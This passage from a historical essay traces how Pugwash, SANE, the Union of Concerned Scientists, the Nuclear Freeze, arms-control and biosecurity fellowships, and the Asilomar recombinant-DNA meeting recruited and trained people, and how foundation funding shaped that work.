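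Participants received no formal training. They read papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days, under a rule that nobody would tell outsiders who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for private talks and organised picnics, concerts and walks. Privacy let people try out half-formed ideas, which Rotblat thought they would have kept to themselves with reporters present. Privacy also suited governments. After the 1960 Moscow conference, the American and British governments began to see Pugwash as a useful channel, and people close to power, such as Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, took part.

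The same arrangements made it hard to bring in younger people. Graduate students could not apply, and could read little about what had happened at the smaller meetings. Kraft and Sachse suggest that the founders trusted one another partly because they were alike. Many were of similar age, had made their careers in the 1930s and moved in the same elite circles. Women were rare. A much more varied group might have needed years to build the same trust. Students did not get their own organisation, Student Pugwash, until the end of the 1970s. Christiansen and Simonen say they began *Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) after noticing in 2022 that the "old guard" was getting old and that much of its work was undocumented. Although recruiting by invitation did not make the network large or young, it did keep it going. Pugwash has lasted since 1957, and it had more than thirty national groups by 1972.

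Money was a constant problem. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman born in Pugwash, paid for three of the first five conferences. But he also campaigned for better relations with Moscow and exchanged gifts with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1959 the American members of the committee publicly distanced themselves from Eaton, and Pugwash stopped asking him for money.

It struggled to replace him. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes figures collected by the historian Paul Rubinson. The American group's leaders thought they needed $50,000 in 1963, but in most years they had about half that. The group's income in 1964 was $21,000. The Ford Foundation later gave substantial help, at one point about $20,000 a year. The shortage affected recruitment because most scientists could not afford to travel abroad, and those from remote countries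 were the most likely to miss out.

### The charge of Soviet influence

Pugwash's critics said it served Moscow. In *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly accused its participants of spreading their line through the highest levels of American government. She pointed out that Wiesner and Walt Rostow had attended the Moscow conference weeks before becoming planners for President Kennedy. After Pugwash and Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, *Pugwashing the Truth* quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who thought most members might have been dupes but the operation made them "unwitting tools of the Kremlin". The article conceded that only Soviet documents or surviving participants could show whether Moscow had created or nurtured Pugwash.

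Rotblat agreed that the Soviet government had tried to use Pugwash, but said its attempts were clumsy and failed. At the first conference a Soviet interpreter added party propaganda to a colleague's statement, until Eugene Rabinowitch, a native Russian speaker, corrected the translation in front of everyone. In 1960 Moscow invited Pugwash to send delegates to a world congress on disarmament, but Rotblat persuaded the committee to refuse. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had presented the invitation, thanked him in private, because Pugwash would have been useless as a channel if the West stopped trusting it. Western governments also tried to influence the guest lists. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled telling them that "we can manage on our own".

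These stories come from an interested witness, but they are evidence against the claim that Moscow ran the organisation. Moscow may still have benefited from it. Kraft and Sachse have no doubt that the Soviet government saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests, and the Western organisers knew this. They accepted Soviet colleagues with direct links to the Kremlin because those links made the conversations worth having. A conference of independent Soviet dissidents would have been freer of government influence but much less useful.

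### Pauling's petition and the baby-tooth survey

Most people worried about fallout were never invited to Pugwash. Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate who had signed the manifesto, asked scientists only to sign an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He drafted it in May 1957 with the biologist Barry Commoner and with Condon, who was by then at Washington University in St Louis. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries, and the total later passed 11,000.

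Signing the petition took a minute and committed nobody to further work. The US government had played down the danger of fallout, and through the petition thousands of scientists said publicly that it was wrong. Signing still carried some risk. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped to collect signatures, and Pauling refused, saying that these helpers might suffer reprisals.

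The baby-tooth survey recruited people with no scientific training. Scientists and residents in St Louis had formed the Committee for Nuclear Information, and in December 1958 it began asking families for their children's milk teeth. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive element that behaves like calcium in the body. It settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and ends up in growing bones and teeth. A milk tooth therefore shows how much strontium-90 a child absorbed around the time of birth. The physician Louise Reiss led the survey in its early years. Parents filled in a card about the child, who got a badge in return. By 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth.

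Volunteers had to understand why a tooth was evidence of exposure to strontium-90, so they learned more than people who only signed a petition, and they had a reason to follow the results. In November 1961 Reiss published the first results in *Science*, showing that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. This was evidence of exposure, though not of illness.

The survey's timing limited what it could have contributed to the 1963 treaty. Children lose their first milk teeth at about six, so most of those born during the heaviest testing, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, had not lost any by then, and the most striking measurements came later. Before the treaty, the survey probably mattered more because it got tens of thousands of families talking about fallout. It relied on a few trained chemists and physicians and was not designed to train more.

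### SANE and the student groups

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 as a small group of prominent people, including Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*. They had not planned a membership organisation, but their newspaper advertisement that November brought in so many letters and donations that local groups formed. By the summer of 1958, SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members. A student wing started the same year. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) is a standard history of the wider protest movement.

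Because SANE had open membership, it had to decide what to do about communists, a question Pugwash could settle quietly through its guest list. In May 1960, shortly before a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden in New York, Senator Thomas Dodd, whose subcommittee was also pursuing Pauling, questioned the rally's chief organiser about communist ties. The organiser refused to answer, and Cousins asked him to step down. After the rally, the national board declared that supporters of communist or other totalitarian doctrines were not welcome as members.

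The board adopted the rule because SANE wanted to influence senators, and Dodd could have discredited it with a single hearing. But the board was asking local leaders to question their own volunteers, and many New York chapters left or lost their charters over the rule. Pauling was among those who protested. Many in the student wing saw the policy as giving in to the same kind of investigation that had silenced scientists ten years before. The quarrel continued until the student wing broke up in about 1962. SANE kept its access to politicians but lost touch with many of the people who might have led it in the 1970s.

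The Student Peace Union was better placed to recruit those students. Pacifists and young socialists had founded it in Chicago in 1959, and it blamed both blocs for the arms race. That position put off anyone loyal to Moscow, so the union had less need for a rule excluding them. At its height it had a few thousand members, and in February 1962 it helped bring several thousand students to Washington to protest against testing and fallout shelters. Its members learned to run meetings, write leaflets and organise marches, but hardly anyone was teaching them arms control as a profession.

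### How much the campaigns contributed to the test-ban treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

The best evidence of Pugwash's influence is testimony. Solly Zuckerman took part in the official negotiations and was then the British government's chief scientific adviser. Rotblat quotes him as saying decades later that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". Karnofsky, writing for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, thought Rubinson's review of the literature made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced international politics. Historians most often link Pugwash to the 1963 test-ban treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Rubinson cites people closely involved in both negotiations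 who credited the conferences. Rubinson also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his opposition to nuclear weapons.

Rubinson (2019) warns in *Pugwash literature review* that private meetings, a complicated structure and the lack of an institutional archive make it difficult to get a full picture of Pugwash or its influence. Kraft and Sachse add that its leaders preferred to do sensitive business in person or by telephone. A remark over dinner might have reached a minister through two other people and left no trace. The privacy that made Pugwash useful therefore makes it very hard to estimate how much difference the group made, and praise from people who enjoyed the conferences can't replace the missing evidence.

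Cousins's case is easier to trace. Kraft and Sachse cite research on his work from October 1962 to August 1963 as an unofficial courier between Kennedy and Khrushchev, the two men who had to agree on a test ban. Cousins led SANE, but he carried the messages as a trusted individual, and SANE's chapters had little to do with it.

Public opinion plausibly influenced the treaty, and the terms fit that explanation. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout, which worried parents in St Louis. But the difficulty of verification is another good explanation for the terms. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, while a ban on underground tests would have needed inspections on Soviet territory, and the two sides could not agree on how many. Governments that cared nothing for public opinion might have settled on the same compromise.

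The campaigns had also been running for years without a treaty. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Rotblat and his colleagues heard the news during a conference in Vermont, and the Soviets soon set off the largest bomb ever tested. The big change before the 1963 treaty was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason of their own to reduce the danger. By then the campaigners had probably made a ban more popular and easier to ratify, and Pugwash and Cousins had helped the two sides understand each other. But it seems very unlikely that they could have produced the treaty without the crisis.

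The treaty removed most of the fallout but did not stop the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Once testing moved underground, the issue that had drawn in parents and students seemed less urgent. The Student Peace Union collapsed in 1964, and many young activists turned to civil rights and then to the war in Vietnam. Pugwash, which had never depended on public alarm, kept meeting. In 1967 its participants opened an unofficial channel between Washington and Hanoi.

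## Nuclear arms control as a career and a mass campaign, 1969 to today

The Vietnam War drew young activists away from campaigning against nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, but by the end of the decade it had also brought some of their professors into politics. In the 1970s foundations began paying people to study arms control full time. By the early 1980s the United States had a small profession of arms-control experts and a mass campaign against nuclear weapons many times its size.

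### The research stoppage at MIT

Late in 1968 a group of science students at MIT called for a research strike. Kurt Gottfried, a physicist visiting from Cornell, rewrote their statement so that senior colleagues might sign it. Gottfried recalled that it "struck a chord", according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. The Vietnam War was going badly, President Johnson had decided to deploy missile defences, and Richard Nixon had just won the presidency. Fifty senior professors signed the statement, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, and it then went round the whole faculty. It survives as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), which begins by calling the misuse of scientific knowledge a major threat to the existence of mankind.

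The students organised as the Science Action Coordinating Committee and the professors as the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). The two groups argued over the word "strike", which some found too confrontational, according to Inside Higher Ed. The professors mostly got their way. On 4 March 1969 MIT held a one-day research stoppage, with talks on what science was contributing to the war and what scientists could do about it. According to a review on Bunk, a site about American history, the professors persuaded the university to endorse the day, while students could either attend the talks or strike on their own terms.

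The endorsement removed most of the pressure that a strike would have put on MIT. It probably made recruitment easier, because a doctoral student could come to the talks without defying a supervisor. The student committee faded within a few years, while UCS hired staff, took up nuclear reactor safety and later climate change, and opened its membership to anyone who donated. UCS had 80,000 members and 130 staff by 2009, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009). Those members were mostly supporters, so the number doesn't show how many scientists had joined.

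Experts and an alarmed public soon helped each other in the dispute over missile defence, as the physicist Frank von Hippel describes in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). The Defense Department planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, and people living near the sites objected. Two government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, had explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool the system with decoys. Their article gave members of Congress who were hearing from angry suburban residents a technical argument they could follow. In August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie for the Senate to approve money for the first two sites, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

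### Arms control becomes a career

Garwin and Bethe belonged to the generation that had built the bombs. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist and former president of the atomic scientists' federation, worried that nobody would replace them. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, now ran the Ford Foundation and shared the worry. In 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard got $3 million, and Cornell got $400,000 over five years. MIT, Stanford and an institute in Geneva also received grants. Bundy bypassed the foundation's usual procedures, so his friendship with Doty strongly influenced where the new field grew.

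Harvard's centre supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year, 21 in its second, and more than 400 in its first 25 years, or about 16 a year. A fellowship gave a young physicist or political scientist a salary, colleagues and time to write. The centres also took people from several disciplines. Physicists and political scientists worked together on Cornell's first project, a study of the American air war in Indochina.

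Scientists could also learn politics by working in it. In 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and several professional societies began paying scientists to spend a year on the staff of a member of Congress or a congressional committee. One of the first seven fellows, the biologist Jessica Tuchman Mathews, went on to the National Security Council and later ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The physicist Rush Holt, a fellow in the early 1980s, was later elected to Congress. The program expanded to federal agencies and has since placed several thousand people, most of whom worked on subjects other than nuclear weapons.

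The MacArthur Foundation entered the field in 1984 and soon became its most important funder. Ruth Adams, the long-time editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, directed its peace programme for seven years, during which it gave $133 million to 655 recipients. Some of the money went to fellowships at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). The SSRC-MacArthur programme took doctoral students and recent PhDs and encouraged them to learn a second field, so that a physicist might study foreign policy. Applicants competed on a research proposal. IEFA's *Dissertation Fellowships On Peace And Security In The Changing World*, a listing for students, lists seven awards of $17,500, or $122,500 in stipends for one round. The fellowships were cheap compared with an endowed centre, but a centre could still employ people after their fellowships ended.

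Younger people had fewer ways to enter the field. Student Pugwash, named after the invitation-only Pugwash conferences, held its first international student conference in San Diego in 1979, then set up campus chapters. It discussed the ethics of science and technology generally, from energy to genetics. This broad scope made it easy for undergraduates to join but gave them little preparation for work on nuclear weapons. Summer schools offered more technical training. ISODARCO, an Italian school on disarmament, had begun in the 1960s, and from 1989 UCS helped run an annual summer meeting where young physicists from several countries presented research on arms control to one another.

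### What became of the fellows

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, a smaller programme founded in 1987, has the best public record of later careers. It pays recent graduates to work for several months at a Washington organisation concerned with peace and security. A board selects fellows each spring and autumn. Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Impact* counts 222 fellowships, about six a year, to 134 women and 88 men. The fellows came from 120 American universities, with at least ten from Brown. Of the 222 fellows, 129 went on to earn a master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate.

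The Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Post Fellowship Careers* lists selected alumni, including a senior official for nuclear material security at the Energy Department and an adviser at the White House budget office. The programme's fuller directory, *For Scoville Fellows*, shows both people who stayed in the field and people who left it or moved to its edges. Jessica Bufford, a 2013 fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large non-profit in Washington, is now a senior programme officer there. A 2015 fellow analyses cyber threats for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and a fellow from 2000 owns a consulting firm.

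These records show that the programme has fed people into the profession for nearly forty years, but not how many of them would have entered it without the fellowship. A graduate who wins a competitive peace fellowship was probably going to look for such work anyway, and the programme doesn't report what happened to the finalists it turned down. Comparing the fellows with those finalists would help show the programme's effect, and would be fairly easy to do.

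### How the Nuclear Freeze recruited

The 1980s campaign needed far more people than any fellowship could supply. Randall Forsberg, who wrote its founding text, had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and then studied defence policy at MIT. In 1980 Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to explain on a doorstep, and because it applied to both sides, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted to disarm only America.

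Organisers in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including many that voted for Ronald Reagan that day. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. A town meeting or ballot drive gave a local group a deadline, a result and a reason to knock on strangers' doors. Churches, Quaker groups and existing peace organisations supplied many of the first volunteers. A small national clearing house in St Louis passed information between the groups.

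The freeze campaign grew quickly. Up to a million people attended a rally in New York on 12 June 1982. That November the freeze was on the ballot in nine states and won in eight, and about 60% of the roughly 18 million people who voted on freeze measures across the country supported them. In Han's terms, the campaign was both mobilising and organising. Voting took supporters almost no effort, but somebody in each town had to gather signatures, chair meetings and find the next volunteer.

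Foundations paid for only a small part of this. The Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds together spent about $7 million, or less than $1 million a year, building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, according to *Give Peace a Grant* by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of conservative-leaning donors. The Ploughshares Fund, which started in 1981 to pool donations for disarmament groups, has since distributed more than $100 million.

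### Physicians and campus groups

Physicians organised through their profession. Physicians for Social Responsibility had been nearly dormant when Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician working in Boston, helped to revive it at the end of the 1970s. Its speakers went from city to city and described what a one-megaton explosion would do there, including how many people would be severely burned and how few hospital beds would be left for them. They concluded that medicine would have no useful response to a nuclear war, so doctors had to prevent one. This argument let doctors oppose the arms race as part of their job, which fits McAdam's point that recruitment works by appealing to an identity people already value.

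The organisation had tens of thousands of members by the middle of the decade. In 1980 American and Soviet cardiologists founded an international federation of such groups, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Many of these doctors gave talks and donated money while continuing to practise medicine, so the campaign grew without having to create jobs for them. However, few became specialists who could advise a government on a treaty.

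In November 1981, UCS sponsored teach-ins on nuclear war at about 150 colleges. Brandeis University's *Nuclear Disarmament (1959-1987)* reports that more than 500 students and staff attended the one at Brandeis, and it traces the creation of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War to this event. By 1986, Brandeis had a chapter of that network and two other student groups on the same subject, and the three held a joint awareness week.

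Outside help of this kind can change a student movement. In *Philanthropy and US Student Movements*, Brown uses four case studies to examine how funding affected student movements' capacity, strategy and influence. The movements include free speech and racial justice campaigns and Vietnam-era protests, so they offer only indirect evidence about the anti-nuclear groups. Still, the campus groups of the 1980s depended on UCS and similar bodies for speakers and materials, which a student chapter can't easily replace if its parent organisation turns to another issue.

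### The missile-defence pledge

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to build a shield against ballistic missiles. Critics called it Star Wars. The programme offered universities a lot of money, and in 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted a pledge not to seek or accept the money. They argued that a reliable shield was not technically feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

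The organisers recruited one department at a time. A physicist in each department took the pledge to colleagues, who could see how many others there had already signed. By May 1986 about 6,500 academics had signed, including 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. By 1987 the signatories included more than half of the physicists in the country's top twenty departments and a majority of the faculty in 120 other physics and engineering departments.

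Signers gave up a possible source of income, which Pauling's petition had not required. How much they sacrificed varied greatly. A particle theorist who would never have applied for missile-defence money lost nothing, while someone working on lasers might have lost a laboratory, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. It also covers academics, who would not have built most of the system. Defence contractors and the national weapons laboratories received most of the money, and they continued the work.

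The pledge mattered more as evidence to Congress that the physicists best placed to judge the programme mostly distrusted it. Congress was then giving Reagan less for missile defence than he asked for, though worries about the budget and the 1972 treaty also explain those cuts. In 1987 a study panel of the American Physical Society, some of whose members had access to classified research, concluded that it would take a decade or more just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. Officials probably found the panel's technical judgement harder to dismiss than the boycott.

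The pledge also led some of its organisers into careers in arms control. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, two young physicists who had helped run it at Cornell, both held SSRC-MacArthur fellowships and then had long careers at UCS, where they worked on missile defence and ran the summer meetings for younger physicists. The campaign recruited them, the fellowship trained them, and UCS, founded in 1969, employed them. Two careers are too few to show how common this path was.

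### Effects on policy

The Freeze's most direct results were votes. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The House resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. New American missiles arrived in Europe on schedule at the end of 1983. Many people who liked the idea evidently voted on other issues in 1984, when Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

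There is a better case that the campaign changed what Reagan thought he had to say and offer. In the spring of 1982, as the movement was growing fastest, Reagan proposed talks on large cuts in long-range missiles and began saying that a nuclear war could not be won. The Soviet position had not softened by then, so that can't explain the change, but pressure from European allies and protesters might. The cuts came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and Reagan's supporters credit the military build-up for them. Von Hippel lists both the Freeze and Gorbachev's appointment among the events that made the end of the arms race possible. That seems right, but Gorbachev was probably much more important.

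Influence on nuclear testing is easier to trace. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and the Reagan administration refused to join in. A Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev suggested to von Hippel that an outside group could verify the halt. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, pursued the idea, and in July 1986 American seismologists set up a monitoring station near the main Soviet test site. Inspection had been the main obstacle to a full test ban in 1963. With Americans now monitoring for explosions inside the Soviet Union, supporters of a ban in Congress pressed for negotiations, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium. Von Hippel took part in these events and may overrate the scientists' role, but the sequence is specific, and the scientists removed a real objection to a ban. The mass campaign had helped to elect and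 encourage the members of Congress who made use of their work.

The profession's strongest claim to have influenced policy is the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. In 1991 Ashton Carter, a physicist and future secretary of defence, helped to lead a group at Harvard's centre that wrote a report on the danger of losing control of the arsenal, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur. The *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of the evidence commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), finds that the Harvard report played a significant role in convincing Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and their colleagues, that the matter was urgent.

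Carl Robichaud, then a programme officer at Carnegie, went further in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), saying that without philanthropy the programme would have come much later, if at all. Carnegie was one of the funders, though, and Nunn sat on its board. Even without any report, Washington would have made some response to the collapse of a nuclear superpower. But the timing mattered, and experts who had spent years on the subject could produce a workable plan within months. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* page lists Paul Rubinson's broader case study of what philanthropy did for nonproliferation and threat reduction.

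### What lasted after the Cold War

The mass campaign shrank first. The Freeze merged with the older group SANE in 1987, and the combined organisation lost members and income as the danger seemed to pass. Physicians for Social Responsibility took on environmental health. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 had given supporters much of what they had marched for, so they had a better reason to stop campaigning than the atomic scientists had in 1947. But few people were left to object when arms control later broke down.

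Foundations lost interest too. *Foundations In Security*, Pasic's survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the late 1990s, cites research showing that grants for peace, security and international affairs fell while total foundation giving rose. Part of the fall may reflect how grants were labelled, since funders had begun to count migration and the environment as security questions. Either way, there was less funding for young missile specialists. Ford turned to domestic causes, while MacArthur kept a nuclear programme but spread its security money over more subjects.

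Cornell's experience shows how hard it was to make the field permanent. In 1978 Ford offered the university's peace studies programme a $500,000 endowment. Cornell was to add $250,000 and pay the programme at least $30,000 a year from its own budget, with later increases. Cornell never made the annual payments. In 1983 one of its vice presidents drafted a memo warning that the university might be "delinquent", but the memo had no effect. By then Bundy had left Ford, and the foundation did not enforce the agreement. The endowment did help the programme survive, and its weekly seminar still meets.

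Funders also shaped the field. Robichaud estimated in 2014 that Carnegie and MacArthur each gave about $10 million a year to nuclear issues and Ploughshares $4 million to $5 million. Carnegie, MacArthur and the Stanton Foundation, which pays for fellowships and professorships, did not fund advocacy. Robichaud thought this left the sector with strong research but fairly weak advocacy, and that its experts struggled to interest the public or press policymakers. Young people without a technical background had generally given the subject little attention.

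### MacArthur's withdrawal

In 2015 MacArthur began a larger and more concentrated effort, called a "Big Bet", on which it spent about $100 million by 2020. An evaluation published in 2021 found that the number of nuclear weapons had hardly changed and that the international agreements limiting them were considerably weaker than at the start. It also found no clear route from the grants to the strategy's longer-term goals. That year the foundation said it would leave the field after $30 million of final grants.

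People in the field disagree about the reason. Some took the evaluation as a verdict on their work, while others blamed internal politics and new priorities at the foundation. The evaluation was a harsh test, because no set of American non-profit groups could have stopped relations between Russia and the United States from deteriorating over those five years. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon, who had written a book with MacArthur's support, argues that in arms control the things that don't happen, such as nuclear explosions, also count as successes. But a funder could use that argument to defend almost any grant.

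Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quoted the MacArthur Foundation's own estimate that it supplied around 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts MacArthur's share at roughly a third, or about $15 million of $47 million a year. The two estimates probably differ in what they count as nuclear funding. Toma, who had run an association of the field's funders, expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because the effective altruist funder Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million.

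The shortfall is worse for recruitment than its size suggests, because MacArthur gave large grants over several years, which let organisations hire people and keep them, and because it supported some groups that had few other big donors. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but was urging donors to step in, so the forecast deserves some discount. MacArthur's final grants softened the change. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the largest share at that point, $9.2 million, went to six partnerships for dialogue on nuclear issues, with recipients including the Stimson Center and the *Bulletin*.

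### Recruiting physicists again

In 2020 a group of physicists, several of them veterans of the 1980s, set up what is now the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction. They recruited largely through talks in university physics departments, where the missile-defence pledge had also spread. The coalition had about a thousand members by October 2023, when it met in Trieste to discuss going international. Joining takes far less commitment than changing careers, so the coalition also created a fellowship with the Arms Control Association. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *2023 Next-Generation Fellowship* describes a year in which graduate students, postdocs and early-career physicists and engineers would work with a senior expert on a policy memo, which might become an article, and could attend a training workshop in Washington.

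That design helps young physicists who want to write about warheads but may not know anyone who does. It does less about the shortage of paid jobs they face next. The Scoville programme's records give reason to worry about those jobs. Its fellows have worked at 41 organisations, but only 25 of these are current partners, and many of the others have closed or left Washington. The programme is still running, and Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* lists eight fellows who started between spring 2025 and spring 2026, at hosts that include UCS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

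Most of the other openings in 2026 are for people who have already chosen the field. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, requires a research proposal and a letter of recommendation from applicants to its *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* pays a postdoctoral fellow $101,000 for 2026-27, nearly as much as a whole round of the old SSRC dissertation stipends, before allowing for inflation. Stanford's CISAC, a descendant of the 1970s centres, named new fellows for the same year and thanked MacArthur for supporting one of them, so some of the foundation's money is still supporting fellows after its withdrawal.

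A few programmes are new. Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* is open to emerging and established leaders and teaches them to plan for several possible futures. The programme includes a final project, and fellows are expected to apply the training in their existing or intended work, according to Ploughshares' *2026 Nuclear Futures Fellows Application Guidelines* (2026). In June 2026 the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, announced its first fellowship on nuclear ethics after a 2025 meeting on "nuclear complacency", according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Carnegie Council and HFG Launch Nuclear Ethics and Security Fellowship* (2026).

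The American government has meanwhile cut its support. Since 2008 the Defense Department's Minerva programme had funded university research on security, much of it by scholars early in their careers. Its budget reached $46.8 million in 2024, about as much as Toma's estimate for all private nuclear philanthropy, though only some of Minerva's money went to nuclear subjects. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva and dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which had funded doctoral fellowships since the 1980s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

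## Biology, nanotechnology and the first AI recruiters, 1975 to 2021

In the mid-1970s, while the Ford Foundation was funding arms-control centres, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments for fear of creating new diseases. Within a few years they agreed on safety rules and went back to work, leaving no organisation to recruit successors. Nanotechnology's early advocates found eager followers in the 1980s but fell out with the chemists whose help they needed. The first AI safety recruiters started out in much the same way, but by 2021 they had a small research field.

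### Asilomar's guest list

The biologists' fears concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg put the experiment off that autumn, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

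At a summer school in Sicily that year, 26 of about a hundred students asked for an evening session on genetic engineering, according to Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). Around eighty people came and argued over beer until midnight about whether anyone should do such work at all, though Berg would rather have talked about health hazards.

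Students had little say in what followed. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg decided the final guest list himself. About 90 guests were American and another 60 came from twelve other countries, and none represented an organisation. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist on the organising committee, said a year later that "pretty old people" had done the real talking, while the graduate students were "all very quiet".

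Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the Vietnam protests, sent an open letter demanding public involvement but had nobody at the meeting to argue for it. One member told an interviewer that it would have been "a set-up" to send a single left-winger to a meeting of 150. The group's article *Gene Implantation* complained that nearly all the guests were research directors.

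The biologists had come to agree on safety rules, and on the last morning they approved provisional ones, with only four or five people voting against. The next day, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health adopted the rules for federally funded laboratories.

That speed is probably the main reason no recruiting body followed. A federal agency now oversaw the rules, through a committee that was still meeting in 1990, and the attendees had research to do. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, remembers scientists queuing at a payphone to tell colleagues about advances they had just heard about, according to Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, notes that the scientists resolved the issue before lasting opposition could form. The atomic scientists did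 have an opponent to organise against, and even their federation began to shrink within weeks of winning.

This may not have mattered much for laboratory accidents. Berg points out that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented public health hazard, so an organisation devoted to that danger would have had less and less to do.

One working group at Asilomar wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered biological weapons, but the organisers had ruled the subject off the agenda. Berg defends this decision by saying that such uses were still far in the future, though Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme based on recombinant DNA. The conference did nothing to find the new people that work against such weapons would have needed for decades.

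The dispute did recruit people outside the profession. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how it played out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the research. In the spring of 1976, Science for the People's MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, linking the genetic hazard to everyday complaints such as poor training and having nowhere clean to eat. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings, and the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board whose members included physicians and clerical workers. Dozens of nearby communities later passed their own rules. Like Asilomar, the Cambridge campaign led to regulations but did not produce a steady supply of specialists.

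### Biosecurity fellowships

Biosecurity is the work of preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms. In 2012 the UPMC Center for Health Security, which has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, founded the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) with support from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. The program takes 25 to 30 people a year, many of them already working in government, research or medicine. Fellows keep their jobs and attend three multi-day workshops, where they learn about parts of the field outside their own and meet senior experts.

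The Defense Department paid for ELBI's first five years and then planned to stop, for reasons Open Philanthropy understood to be unrelated to the programme's quality. In October 2016 the foundation granted $2,744,000 for three years, or about $33,000 per fellow, though some of the money was for alumni events. Open Philanthropy thought the field lacked a "leadership pipeline" and that a shortage of experts would limit how fast its own grants could grow. Its good opinion of ELBI rested partly on the judgement of its biosecurity programme officer, Jaime Yassif, a 2012 ELBI fellow. Her appointment shows that the programme could supply people to influential posts, but it also means the funder was relying partly on a graduate's view of the programme.

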